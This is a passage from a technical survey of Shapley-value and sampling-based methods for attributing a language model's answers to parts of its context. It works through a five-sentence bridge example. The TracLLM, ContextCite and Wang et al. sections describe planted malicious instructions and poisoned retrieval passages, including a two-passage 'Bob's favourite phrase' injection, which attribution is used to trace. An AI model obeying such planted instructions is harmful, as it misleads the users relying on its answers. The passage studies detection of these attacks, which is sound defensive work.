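Running the same ordering backwards works much better. The reversed order 4, 2, 1, 5, 3 gives the credits (1, 4, 3, 0, 0), and averaging the credits from the two orderings gives (1, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 2), the exact Shapley values.

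This result does not depend on which ordering was drawn. Any value function splits into building blocks, each of which counts only when all its units are present. In an ordering, the whole weight of a block goes to whichever of its units arrives last. If a block has one unit, that unit gets the full weight in both the ordering and its reverse. If it has two, each arrives last in one of the two orderings, so each gets half the weight on average. These are the same shares that the Shapley value gives them. A single ordering and its reverse therefore give exact Shapley values for every value function whose interactions involve at most two units.

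The argument fails with three units. If three sentences are worth 3 together and nothing otherwise, the forward ordering gives all the credit to the last sentence and the reverse ordering gives it all to the first. Averaging the two orderings gives scores of 1.5, 0 and 1.5, when each sentence should score 1. More orderings fix this because they put different sentences in the middle.

The midpoint formula from the section on exact Shapley values is also exact for pairs and wrong for larger interactions. An ordering and its reverse take two fewer queries than the formula, and their scores for the three sentences at least add up to the correct total of 3, whereas the formula's scores add up to 4.5.

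Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved the result for pairs, which the manual for SHAP, a widely used software library, had claimed without proof. They also showed that larger interactions cause errors only in the scores of the units involved. In one of their examples, two units interact only with each other and three others interact in a more complicated way. One ordering and its reverse gave the first two units their exact scores. The other three got −1.55, 1.48 and 0.34 instead of −1.11, 0.60 and 0.78, though both sets sum to 0.27. In a document, a three-way interaction between some sentences would not cause errors in the score of an unrelated sentence.

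Comparing the scores from two different orderings, each averaged with its reverse, takes few queries and can reveal interactions among three or more units. If the scores differ, then such an interaction exists or the model's answers are random. Agreement doesn't rule out such an interaction, since both orderings may have missed it.

Jansma shows that reversing an ordering reduces the noise in a unit's score exactly when the unit's credits in the two directions have a negative covariance. Reversal doesn't help with a sentence that adds 1 if it arrives first or last and nothing otherwise. The reverse ordering always repeats that sentence's credit, so half of the queries give no new information about it. For a single block of k units, the covariance is always negative, but reversal helps less as the block grows. It removes all the variance for k = 2, half of it for k = 3 and only 11% for k =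 10.

Mitchell and colleagues choose each new ordering to be as different as possible from those already used. In theory, one of their methods makes the error after m orderings shrink in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m. Choosing the orderings takes extra computation, but very little compared with running a large model.

### How many orderings are enough

For a value function with larger interactions, we can still bound the error. Let r be the range of a unit's credit, meaning its largest possible value minus its smallest. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent random numbers, says that the average of m credits misses the Shapley value by ε or more with a probability of at most

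2 · exp(−2mε²/r²).

Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, used this to bound the error for one unit. For d units, the probability that at least one score misses is at most d times as large. Setting that to δ and solving for m gives the version in Jansma's paper:

m ≥ r² · ln(2d/δ) / (2ε²).

With this many orderings, all d scores are within ε of the exact values with a probability of at least 1 − δ. In the bridge example r is 4, because sentence 2 adds between 0 and 4. The table uses this range and δ = 0.05:

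| Units, d | Allowed error, ε | Orderings, m | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 214 | 4,068 |
| 100 | 1 | 67 | 6,635 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 266 | 26,336 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1,062 | 105,140 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 317 | 158,185 |

The number of orderings needed barely grows with d, so the number of queries is linear in d up to a logarithmic factor, but the constant is large. At one second per query, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.5 for 100 sentences would take more than seven hours. Ten orderings guarantee only that the error is at most 2.6, on scores that can't exceed 4.

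The user also has to know r. If the user knows only the range R of the value function, a credit can lie between −R and R, so r may be as large as 2R. For the bridge document, R is 8, and using r = 16 would multiply the number of orderings by 16. The problem is worse for log probabilities, which have no lower limit.

The bound, however, assumes the worst case for every unit at once. If the bridge sentences were part of a 100-sentence document and the other 95 had no effect, I estimate that about 70 orderings would be enough instead of 266, even without reversal. A program can estimate the error for each unit from its own data by dividing the standard deviation of the unit's credits by √m. Maleki and colleagues object that such error margins are strictly valid only as the number of samples goes to infinity, and I think the objection matters for small samples. If an answer needs ten sentences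 together, each gets the credit in one ordering out of ten. After five orderings, any given sentence has a 59% chance of having received only zeros, in which case its estimated error would also be zero.

### KernelSHAP: the same values from a regression

KernelSHAP, the special case of LIME mentioned earlier, comes from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper and leaves the user no kernel width to choose. The intercept must equal v(∅), the scores must sum to v(N) − v(∅), and a set of s units has the weight

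(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ].

If the fit includes every set between the empty and the full document, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. That takes 2ᵈ queries, so the program instead draws sets at random, with probabilities proportional to these weights, and fits the coefficients to the sample.

Drawing sets together with their complements improves the fit for the same reason that reversal improves permutation sampling. Take a set S and the rest of the document, and subtract the value of the rest from the value of S. A pair interaction inside S counts with a plus sign, one inside the rest counts with a minus sign, and one that straddles the two is missing from both. The Shapley values behave identically, because the two halves of a straddling interaction cancel. If no interaction involves more than two units, then

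v(S) − v(rest) = (sum of the scores in S) − (sum of the scores in the rest).

For S = {3, 5}, the left side is 4 − 5 = −1 and the right side is 3.5 − 4.5 = −1. Each set and its complement thus give one exact equation for the scores. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that d − 1 independent equations of this kind, plus the known total, determine all the scores. An ordering and its reverse are a special case, because the set of sentences that have arrived at each step of one is the complement of the set that has arrived at some step of the other.

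The two methods differ when interactions involve more than two units. In the example with two separate groups of units, the first unit has an exact score of −0.82 and no part in the complicated interaction, but KernelSHAP gave it −0.86 after 100 random sets with their complements. Its errors can therefore spread to unrelated sentences. But in another example with ten units, Mayer and Wüthrich found KernelSHAP more accurate for the same number of queries.

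### Leverage SHAP and its guarantee

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are a heuristic. The weights determine how much each set counts in the fit, but drawing sets in proportion to those weights isn't necessarily best. Musco and Witter instead draw sets according to their leverage scores. In a regression, a data point's leverage measures how strongly it affects its own fitted value, and it is high for points that few others could replace.

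Calculating leverage scores for 2ᵈ sets would normally be as hopeless as querying them all. Here, however, the leverage of a set of s units is simply 1/C(d, s), so all the sets of one size add up to 1. Their algorithm, Leverage SHAP, works roughly as follows:

1. Pick a size from 1 to d − 1, all with equal probability.
2. Pick a random set of that size that the sample doesn't yet contain, and add its complement.
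3. Query both, and repeat until the budget runs out.
4. Fit the KernelSHAP regression, with weights that correct for how likely the program was to draw each set.

With 100 units, about 20% of the documents KernelSHAP samples have exactly one unit missing or exactly one unit present, compared with 2% for Leverage SHAP.

The guarantee concerns the quality of the fit. Let E(φ) be KernelSHAP's weighted sum of squared errors over all sets, which the exact Shapley values φ minimise. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, Leverage SHAP returns scores φ̃ for which

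E(φ̃) ≤ (1 + ε) · E(φ),

and the expected number of queries is of the order of

d · log(d/δ) + d/(εδ).

Here ε is the relative excess in the squared error of the fit, not an error in the scores. For fixed ε and δ, the count is nearly linear in d, but the second term can be large. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that term is 2,000d, before multiplying by an unstated constant.

A user cares about the scores, not the fit. For them, Musco and Witter derive

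‖φ̃ − φ‖² ≤ ε · γ · ‖φ‖²,

where ‖φ‖² is the sum of the squared scores. The factor γ compares how badly a linear model with the exact Shapley values fits v with how much those values differ from each other. If nothing interacts, γ is zero. For the bridge document it is about 12, because the two interactions spoil the fit while the five scores are all between 1 and 2. With ε = 0.01 the bound would then allow a squared error of 12% of ‖φ‖². The actual error would be zero as soon as the sample contained four independent complementary pairs, so the bound can be very pessimistic.

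In tests on eight tabular datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the best version of KernelSHAP. In the tests that varied the number of queries, using complements reduced Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of four or more. The models were decision trees, for which a fast exact method provides the true Shapley values. No such method exists for language models, so nobody can measure the error in the same way on a long document. Musco and Witter note that Tyler Chen and others have since proved a guarantee for KernelSHAP as well.

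### Budgets for language models

Applications of these methods to language models use far fewer orderings than the bounds require. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) explained answers from T5-family models, with ten retrieved passages as the input and 100 orderings. Ordinary permutation sampling over the tokens took 12 to 20 hours per question. For 1,000 tokens, 100 orderings already require about 100,000 queries.

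TextGenSHAP reduced this to about an hour or less. It scores passages first and then examines only the important ones in more detail, much as PartitionSHAP does with its hierarchy of units. It also stores the answers the model has given and checks in one pass whether the model would give one of them again, which is faster than generating the answer word by word. With 10 orderings, the larger model needed five minutes, and Enouen and colleagues report that fewer than 100 orderings can be enough. But their scores aren't quite Shapley values, because they treat decreases in an answer's probability as zero.

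*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) uses subsets of tokens rather than orderings. It queries the model on every version of the document with one token removed, plus a random share of the other subsets, and measures each answer's similarity to the original answer by the words they share. A token's score is the average similarity with the token present minus the average with it absent. If the sample includes every subset, the scores are essentially those of the equal-weight regression from the previous section, which differ from the Shapley values when three or more units interact.

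Sampling a fixed share of all subsets also requires a number of queries that grows exponentially with the input. In their tests, the random subsets improved accuracy only once the share reached 40%, which is about 420,000 queries for 20 tokens. The printed algorithm, by contrast, caps the total at d queries, probably by mistake, so only the leave-one-out runs remain. On the bridge document it would return (−0.5, −1.75, 2, 2, −1.75) before normalisation. These are the leave-one-out scores, scaled up slightly and shifted to sum to zero, and they make the two sentences that state the answer look the most harmful.

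I don't find the evidence for TokenSHAP convincing either. The test inserted random words into prompts and measured how much lower they scored than the real words. The gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP but 0.017 for scores assigned at random, which should show no gap.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues used permutation sampling to find malicious passages that had made Llama 3.1 8B give a wrong answer. With 50 retrieved passages and ten orderings, or at most 492 queries, it found 82% of them on questions from the Natural Questions dataset, while leave-one-out found 24%. Leave-one-out missed most of them because the attack plants several passages that can each cause the wrong answer, so removing one changes little. Ten orderings are too few for accurate scores, but finding the malicious passages requires only a good ranking.

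Even so, the simpler method of querying the model with each passage alone did better in that comparison. It found 87% in 1.8 seconds, while permutation sampling took 152 seconds. This method works when one passage is enough to cause the answer, but it would give sentences 3 and 4 of the bridge document a score of zero.

Wang and colleagues also tried averaging only each unit's largest credits, for example the top 20%. With enough orderings, the bridge sentences would then score (1, 4, 3, 3, 4). Every sentence that matters in some combination stands out, but the scores sum to 15, so they no longer divide up the effect of 8.

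### The price: heavily cut documents

Random orderings reveal distant interactions because they pass through documents with most of the text missing. For 100 units, the queries other than the empty and the full document break down as follows:

| Units missing | Random orderings, Leverage SHAP | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 10% | 29% |
| 11 to 89 | 80% | 41% |
| 90 to 99 | 10% | 29% |

Leave-one-out, C-LIME and window methods such as L-SHAP stay entirely in the first row. A document with 60 random sentences missing is the kind of unnatural input that Miglani and colleagues warn about.

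If the model sees only sentence 3, "Construction began in 1929," and is asked when the bridge opened, it might assign more probability to 1929, making "1932" less likely than with no document. If v({3}) is −2 instead of 0, the exact Shapley values change from (1, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 2) to (1.1, 2.1, 1.1, 1.6, 2.1). Sentence 3's value falls because of a document that no user would submit, while its leave-one-out score stays at 3.

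A small sample can exaggerate the effect. The order 3, 5, 1, 2, 4 begins with this document, and averaging it with its reverse gives (1, 2, 0.5, 1.5, 3). Sentence 5 gains a full point only because it is added after sentence 3 and undoes its effect. Sampling more orderings would bring the scores back toward the exact Shapley values, but the model's odd response to this document affects those values too.

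## Scoring large units first and refining the important ones

Scoring words takes far more queries than scoring sentences. For a document with 100 sentences of 25 words each, leave-one-out (LOO) needs 2,500 queries to score every word, or about 42 minutes at one second per query. L-SHAP with a radius of 1 needs almost 10,000, and C-LIME with ten queries per unit needs 25,000. Although these query counts are all linear in d, they are too high when every word is a unit.

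Most of these queries test words in sentences that have little effect on the answer. Coarse-to-fine methods therefore score the sentences first and split only the important ones into words, much as *AttriBoT* does with paragraphs and sentences. Suppose three sentences are worth splitting. The first pass takes 100 queries. The second covers the other 97 sentences, which stay whole, and the 75 words of the three split sentences. With LOO the total is

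100 + (97 + 75) = 272 queries,

not counting the original. These queries process 675,000 words instead of 6.2 million. A program that stores its results needs only 175 queries, because removing a whole sentence is the same perturbation in both passes.

A third level reduces the count further. If the same document has ten paragraphs, the program can score those first, split two of them into sentences and then split three sentences into words. This takes 10 + 28 + 100 = 138 queries, but each extra level can also discard something important.

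### Refinement in MExGen

MExGen, the framework that includes L-SHAP and C-LIME, divides text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. To find the phrases, Monteiro Paes and colleagues use a dependency tree, which links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. The root word starts as its own phrase. Each branch below it becomes a phrase if it has at most ten tokens, and MExGen divides longer branches in the same way. It then merges fragments that belong together, such as "to" and "the store". In the passage about Beyoncé, the second sentence becomes "Born", "and", "raised", "in Houston" and "she rose to fame in the late 1990s".

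After scoring the sentences, MExGen rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1:

ψᵢ = 2 · (scoreᵢ − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score) − 1.

MExGen refines a sentence if ψᵢ is at least a threshold ϕ and the sentence is among the k highest-scoring. For the five sentences about the Corrie Bridge, the LOO scores (1, 0, 3, 3, 0) become (−1/3, −1, 1, 1, −1). With ϕ = 1/3 and k = 3, MExGen splits only sentences 3 and 4. It then scores the smaller units together with the unsplit sentences.

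The experiments used these settings:

| Task | Model | Sentences refined, at most | Threshold ϕ | New units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | DistilBART | 3 | 1/3, or 0.3 for L-SHAP | Phrases |
| Summarisation | Four larger models | Top 25% | None | Phrases |
| Question answering | Flan-T5-Large, Llama 3 8B | 1 | None | Words |

The rescaling always gives the highest-scoring sentence a 1, so MExGen refines at least one sentence even if the document had no effect on the output and all the scores are noise. Requiring a minimum score before rescaling would prevent this.

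Refinement doesn't always reduce the number of queries either. For summaries by the larger models, C-LIME's second pass uses as many queries as the whole document has phrases. If 100 sentences have five phrases each, that means 500 queries, the same as LOO on every phrase. Refinement reduces the number of units to 200, which gives each of them 2.5 queries on average. (The paper reports a ratio of about 5, but the ratio has to stay below about 4 when a quarter of the sentences are split, because roughly a quarter of all phrases are then units.)

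It's also unclear how much users want the finer scores. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 56% preferred explanations with phrases and 44% preferred whole sentences, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### PartitionSHAP: repeated splits with a query limit

PartitionSHAP, part of the SHAP library, starts with the whole text and keeps splitting it in two, following a tree of spans. SHAP's documentation says the method computes Owen values, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. For each split, the program uses two new queries to measure what each half adds with and without the other half, then averages the two results for each half.

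Suppose the first split of the bridge document separates sentences 1 and 2 from sentences 3, 4 and 5. The empty document has value 0, the first half alone has value 5, the second half alone has value 7, and the full document has value 8. The first half therefore adds 5 without the second half and 1 with it, for an average of 3. The second half adds 7 without the first half and 3 with it, for an average of 5. PartitionSHAP has now used four queries to divide the total of 8 between the two halves.

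The program then splits each half in both contexts, so one split leads to four smaller problems. For the five sentences, a full run takes 20 queries and returns the exact Shapley values, (1, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 2). Any tree gives exact values as long as no interaction involves more than two units. With larger interactions, the result depends on the tree. For example, if three sentences are worth 3 only in combination, the one the program separates first gets 1.5 and the other two get 0.75 each.

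A full run on d tokens with a balanced tree takes about 2d²/3 queries, or roughly 700,000 for 1,024 tokens. The code in SHAP's *_partition.py* therefore stops after 500 queries by default. That would be enough to split a text evenly into 16 spans (172 queries) but not 32 (684). The program instead always splits the span with the largest weighted effect next, and when it reaches the limit, it spreads the credit of each unsplit span over its tokens. SHAP's *Partition explainer* describes this sharing as reasonable for text, where giving credit to a continuous passage makes sense.

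The queue of spans has no cutoff, unlike MExGen's refinement rule, so a low-scoring span can still be split if enough queries remain. But a span may have almost no total effect because one of its sentences makes the answer more likely and another makes it less likely. The program then leaves that span until last and may miss both effects.

### HEDGE: choosing where to split

PartitionSHAP follows a tree that it has before it measures any effects. HEDGE, by Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, chooses each split from the classifier's behaviour. For every possible place to cut a span, it computes the interaction between the two parts A and B,

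v(S with A and B) − v(S with A) − v(S with B) + v(S),

and averages this over sets S of neighbouring spans. It cuts where the interaction is lowest and repeats until only single words are left. For the negative film review "a waste of good performance", the resulting hierarchy shows how "waste of" outweighs the positive word "good".

This takes many queries. If the program stores no results, it has to score 4,950 candidate cuts over the whole run for a text of 100 words, and each cut can take 16 queries when there are two neighbouring spans. HEDGE also scores a span by how far the predicted class is ahead of the next most likely class when the classifier sees only that span, but a model that writes free text has no such classes.

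On film reviews from the SST dataset, deleting the words that HEDGE ranked highest lowered the predicted probability slightly more than deleting those chosen by LOO, LIME or any of the Shapley methods tested. But HEDGE scores each word using only the classifier's output for that word alone, so this comparison would have come out the same with any hierarchy. *PE* (2024) notes that HEDGE neglects interactions between non-adjacent parts of the text, and that a later method that includes them is slow.

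### TracLLM: searching a long context

Wang and colleagues developed TracLLM to find the K passages that contributed most to an answer. It divides the context into groups, scores each group as one unit, and keeps the K with the highest scores. It then splits each of these in half and repeats the process until each group contains a single passage.

With 200 passages and K = 5, TracLLM first scores eight groups of 25, keeps five and splits each in half, which gives ten groups of 12 or 13. It repeats this until the sixth round, when it scores single passages. With 20 random orderings per round to estimate Shapley values, the search takes at most 1,052 queries, compared with 3,982 for the same number of orderings of all 200 passages. For 2,000 passages, the counts are 1,598 and 39,982. The later queries are also much shorter because the prompt no longer includes the discarded passages. As a result,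 for a fixed K, the total amount of text processed grows in proportion to context length.

TracLLM runs this search three times, scoring groups by LOO, by their value alone, and by the average of the largest 20% of the credits they get in random orderings. A passage that doesn't reach the top K in a search gets a zero from that search. TracLLM then doubles the LOO scores, because they tend to be smaller, and gives each passage the highest of its three scores.

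In the main tests, the researchers planted text that caused Llama 3.1 8B to give a wrong answer, then asked each method for five passages. For NarrativeQA, they inserted a malicious instruction five times into stories averaging about 18,000 words. For HotpotQA, they added five false texts to the database from which the system retrieved 50 passages. The table shows the share of the selected passages that were malicious:

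| Method | NarrativeQA | Time | HotpotQA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 5% | 11 s | 33% | 2 s |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 25% | 3 s | 68% | 1 s |
| Leave-one-out | 21% | 464 s | 27% | 27 s |
| Random orderings (5 and 10) | 71% | 1,043 s | 75% | 146 s |
| ContextCite, 500 queries | 78% | 648 s | 74% | 170 s |
| Each passage alone | 95% | 5 s | 77% | 2 s |
| TracLLM | 96% | 645 s | 80% | 135 s |

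Permutation sampling with 20 random orderings reached 93% on NarrativeQA but took 71 minutes. TracLLM took 11 minutes, which Wang and colleagues consider acceptable for investigating an attack afterwards but not for applications where speed matters.

Querying each passage alone was almost as accurate as TracLLM on NarrativeQA and about 120 times faster. The accuracy gap widened when attackers planted only one malicious instruction per document. TracLLM then found 93% of these instructions, averaged over three datasets, while querying each passage alone found 84%.

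TracLLM's advantage was much larger when the wrong answer required two passages together. In one test, the first passage gave Bob's favourite phrase as "No idea." and the second was an instruction to output Bob's favourite phrase. With GPT-4o mini as the model, TracLLM found 95% of these passages, while testing each passage alone found 14%.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the search finds every responsible passage if the model gives the answer only when all of these passages are present, or whenever at least one of them is. The program must also use exact Shapley values and a value function that is 1 for the original answer and 0 for any other, and K must be at least the number of responsible passages. Under these conditions, a group's Shapley value is positive if it contains a responsible passage and zero otherwise, so the search never discards a responsible passage.

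The proof doesn't cover estimated Shapley values, because a small sample of orderings may give a necessary group no credit. If five passages in separate groups are all necessary, a given group has a 33% chance of getting no credit with five orderings and about a 1% chance with 20.

The bridge document doesn't meet the conditions either, because it contains both redundancy and joint necessity. With K = 2 and exact Shapley values, the search returns sentences 2 and 5 and misses sentences 3 and 4.

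### What the first pass misses

With LOO, the bridge document has the opposite problem. MExGen splits sentences 3 and 4, and the user probably sees "1929" and "three years" highlighted, which suggests that the model calculated the date, although the document states it twice. Sentences 2 and 5 score zero and stay whole, so the word "1932" never gets a score in either, even though the two sentences together contribute 4 of the total effect of 8.

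Larger units don't solve this. If sentences 2 and 5 were in the same paragraph, removing that paragraph would lower the value by at least 4, so the program would probably refine it. But the program would then remove the two sentences one at a time and give each a score of zero.

Using exact Shapley values alone doesn't solve the problem either. The values (1, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 2) rescale to (−1, 1, 0, 0, 1), so a threshold of 1/3 selects sentences 2 and 5 but not 3 and 4. Lowering the threshold to zero would include all four if k is at least 4.

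Combining scores, as TracLLM does, works better here. The effect of each sentence alone is (1, 4, 0, 0, 4), and the LOO scores are (1, 0, 3, 3, 0). Taking the higher score for each sentence gives (1, 4, 3, 3, 4), which rescales to (−1, 1, 1/3, 1/3, 1). All four interacting sentences reach MExGen's threshold of 1/3, again if k is at least 4. In Wang and colleagues' tests, no single scoring method was best in every setting, and the combination did about as well as the best single method or better.

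For the document with 100 sentences, scoring each sentence both ways and refining five of them would take 100 + 100 + (95 + 125) = 420 queries, still far fewer than 2,500. But the second pass, like the first, has to account for repeated information. If the program deletes "1932" from sentence 2 while sentence 5 is still in the document, the answer doesn't change and the word scores zero. To detect the word's effect, the program has to test the words of sentence 2 without sentence 5, for example by querying the model on sentence 2 alone.

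A user can check for missed units by removing all the refined sentences at once, which takes one more query. Without sentences 3 and 4, the bridge document still has a value of 5, so most of the effect must come from text that the program didn't refine. Wang and colleagues use a similar check when an attacker may have planted more than K passages. They remove the passages that TracLLM found, and if the model still gives the same answer, they run the search again. With ten planted instructions and K = 5, this took 2.11 runs on average and found 80% of the malicious passages. Repeating LOO would not help with the bridge document, because sentences 2 and 5 would still score zero with sentences 3 and 4 removed.

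## Methods that use fewer queries than there are units

Coarse-to-fine scoring skips most of the words but still tests every large unit at least once. With fewer queries than units, a linear fit has no unique solution, so it needs an additional assumption. ContextCite assumes that only a few sentences matter, while Liaw and colleagues' sketching algorithm assumes that the output changes smoothly as text fades out. Other methods read the model's internals, which a single run produces for all units.

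### ContextCite: a sparse linear fit

Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep or drop each sentence with probability 1/2, so a typical query contains half the document. They convert the probability p of the original answer to its logit, log[p/(1 − p)], because a probability can't leave the range from 0 to 1 but the predictions of a linear model can. They then fit the scores with the lasso, a linear regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients:

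minimise (1/2n) · Σⱼ [ yⱼ − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢzⱼᵢ ]² + λ · Σᵢ |wᵢ|.

Here n is the number of queries, yⱼ is the logit in query j, and zⱼᵢ is 1 if that query keeps sentence i and 0 otherwise. The coefficient wᵢ is the score of sentence i. In all their experiments λ is 0.01.

The absolute value in the penalty produces zeros. Moving a coefficient away from zero increases the penalty by λ per unit of size, however small the move, so the coefficient stays at zero unless the move reduces the squared error by more than that. A squared penalty adds almost nothing near zero, so it would leave every sentence with a small nonzero score.

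For the bridge document, a fit to all 32 versions on the log-probability scale gives scores of (0.96, 1.96, 1.46, 1.46, 1.96), each equal to the sentence's Shapley value minus 4λ. A fit on the logit scale, which stretches differences close to p = 1, gives (1.32, 2.14, 1.95, 1.95, 2.14) and ranks the sentences in the same order.

### Why s log d queries can be enough

Suppose s of the d sentences matter, each adds w, and nothing interacts. For any sentence, we can compare the average value of the queries that keep it with the average of those that drop it. The difference is about w for a sentence that matters and about zero for one that doesn't, but the random presence of the other sentences adds noise of about w · √(s/n). Among d irrelevant sentences, the largest chance difference is about √(2 ln d) times that noise. The important sentences stand out once w exceeds this, which requires

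n > 2s · ln d.

With two important sentences among 98, as in the document about Antarctica, that is about 18 queries. A document 100 times as long, also with two important sentences, would need about 37. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a theorem for the lasso in which the number of queries also grows as s log d. They used 32 queries on the Antarctica document. The theorem relies on removing each sentence independently with probability one half, which keeps the columns of the regression nearly uncorrelated.

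Interactions also add noise to this calculation. If the bridge sentences were in a 100-sentence document where nothing else mattered, the same comparison would need about 45 queries to pick out sentences 2 and 5, and about 80 to pick out sentences 3 and 4. The lasso may need fewer because it accounts for all the sentences together. In a document of that length, C-LIME rarely removes both copies of a fact in the same query, but here a quarter of the queries lack both.

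A fact is harder to attribute when the context contains more copies of it. Five copies all disappear in one query out of 32 on average, so a run of 32 queries has a 36% chance of never removing all five at once. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list repeated information as a likely cause of failure. They suggest holding back a few queries and checking how well the scores predict them. This check needs few queries, but they can also miss a rare combination.

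Their evidence for sparsity comes from news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it alone changed the probability of a statement by a factor of at least two, and usually found only a few. But this count uses leave-one-out, so it misses redundant sentences such as 2 and 5 in the bridge document.

### How ContextCite did in tests

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured the drop in the answer's log probability. They also summed the scores of the sentences left in random partial documents and checked whether these sums ranked the documents in the same order as the answer's true probability.

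With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity, and more queries could improve it further. Leave-one-out uses one query per sentence, so the savings depend on the dataset. TyDi QA articles average 166 sentences, so 32 queries is about one for every five sentences. On CNN DailyMail, where the news articles average 32 sentences, both methods use about the same number of queries.

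Assuming sparsity is less safe when the units are words. On DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, word-level scores were less accurate at predicting the effects of removing words at random. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that an answer may depend on many words at once, or that words depend on each other too strongly for a linear model.

When documents contained planted malicious instructions, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time, though two of the attack sets had only about 20 examples each. In one apparent miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, not to the planted text. The model also refused without the planted text, so the attribution was probably right.

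The same queries can score every statement in an answer, because each query gives the probabilities of all the answer's tokens. Checking ten statements therefore takes 32 queries rather than 320. However, each statement's score is conditional on the statements before it. If the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the method may not attribute the second sentence to any source, because the model can compute the age from the first.

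### SPEX: looking for sparse interactions

A linear fit can't represent an interaction, however many queries it uses. For the bridge document on the log-probability scale, the best linear fit explains 68% of the variance over the 32 versions. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) instead assume that a few interactions determine the output, and search for them.

They write v as a sum of products. Let zᵢ now be +1 if sentence i is present and −1 if it is missing. Then the bridge document is

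v = 4.25 + 0.5z₁ + z₂ + 0.75z₃ + 0.75z₄ + z₅ − z₂z₅ + 0.75z₃z₄.

This is the Fourier transform of v. It has 32 possible coefficients, one for each subset of the five sentences, but only eight are nonzero here. The coefficient of z₂z₅ is negative because sentences 2 and 5 are redundant, and the coefficient of z₃z₄ is positive because sentences 3 and 4 are both needed. Shapley values can be computed from the coefficients without more queries.

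For 100 units and interactions of up to five units there are about 79 million possible coefficients, too many to test one by one. SPEX finds the large ones as follows:

1. Draw eight random sets of units. For each of the 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose among these sets, query the document that keeps exactly the units lying in an odd number of the chosen sets.
2. Transform the 256 values into 256 totals. Each total is the sum of all the coefficients that the chosen documents can't tell apart. If few coefficients are large, many totals contain only one large coefficient.
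3. Repeat the queries with certain units flipped, so that present units become missing and the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its interaction contains an odd number of flipped units. Flipping sentence 2 changes the sign for z₂z₅, but flipping both 2 and 5 doesn't.
4. Read the pattern of sign changes as a message that names the interaction. SPEX chooses the flips from an error-correcting code, so it can still decode the name if noise has corrupted some of the signs.
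5. Do all this for three independent draws of the sets, so that coefficients that share a total in one draw may be separate in another.

The number of queries is about 3 · 2⁸ · 5 · log₂ d, where d is the number of units. The factor of 5 comes from the code, which Kang and colleagues set to handle interactions of up to about five units. An input of 100 units needs about 25,500 queries, or 255 per unit. Because the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of d, it eventually falls below d, but with these settings that takes an input of about 60,000 units. Kang and colleagues report results for inputs of up to about 1,000 units.

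So SPEX uses fewer queries than testing every interaction would, but no fewer than leave-one-out. On film reviews, HotpotQA and DROP, Kang and colleagues tested how well each method predicted the model's output on 10,000 random partial inputs per example. For long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that give each unit a single score. In "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX found the double negative, while the single-score methods gave "never" and "fails" separate positive scores.

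### ProxySPEX: interactions with fewer queries

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of queries in *ProxySPEX* by also assuming that a large interaction usually comes with large effects of its smaller parts. To check this, they ran SPEX on examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task until it explained more than 90% of the variance, then listed the largest coefficients. They removed one unit at a time from each interaction on the list and checked whether the smaller set was also there. On average, it was there more than 80% of the time. For the bridge document, the figure is 100%, because sentences 2, 3, 4 and 5 all have coefficients of their own.

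ProxySPEX queries the model on random partial inputs and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the results. These are small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. A tree can represent that sentences 3 and 4 are both needed by splitting on sentence 3 and then, where sentence 3 is present, on sentence 4. ProxySPEX then extracts the Fourier coefficients from the finished trees and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

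Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times d · log₂ d queries:

| Units, d | Leave-one-out | Lasso, by the rough formula with s = 5 | ProxySPEX | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 46 | 1,300 to 5,300 | 25,500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 69 | 19,900 to 79,700 | 38,300 |

The ProxySPEX budget exceeds d at every length. For 1,000 units, its upper end also exceeds the SPEX count, because d · log d grows faster than log d. In the two tasks where Butler and colleagues compared the methods, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many queries as SPEX for equally faithful explanations. Across four datasets with 60 to 512 units, its explanations were about 15% to 25% more faithful than the lasso's. The lasso stopped improving as the budget grew, as would happen if interactions caused the remaining error.

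The trees can miss an interaction whose parts have no effect alone. Suppose a review is positive if it contains both "never" and "fails" or neither, and negative if it contains exactly one. Neither word changes the result when averaged over the other, so for a tree built by choosing the most useful split first, splitting on either word doesn't improve its predictions. SPEX doesn't need the parts to have effects of their own, so it may find interactions like this one that the trees miss.

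### Sketching: assuming a smooth response

Liaw and colleagues define a gradual transition between keeping a unit and removing it. In every attention layer, they multiply the weight on unit i by 1 − wᵢ and then rescale the weights to sum to 1. When wᵢ = 0, the unit is fully present, and when wᵢ = 1, it is hidden from the rest of the text. The remaining tokens keep their positions.

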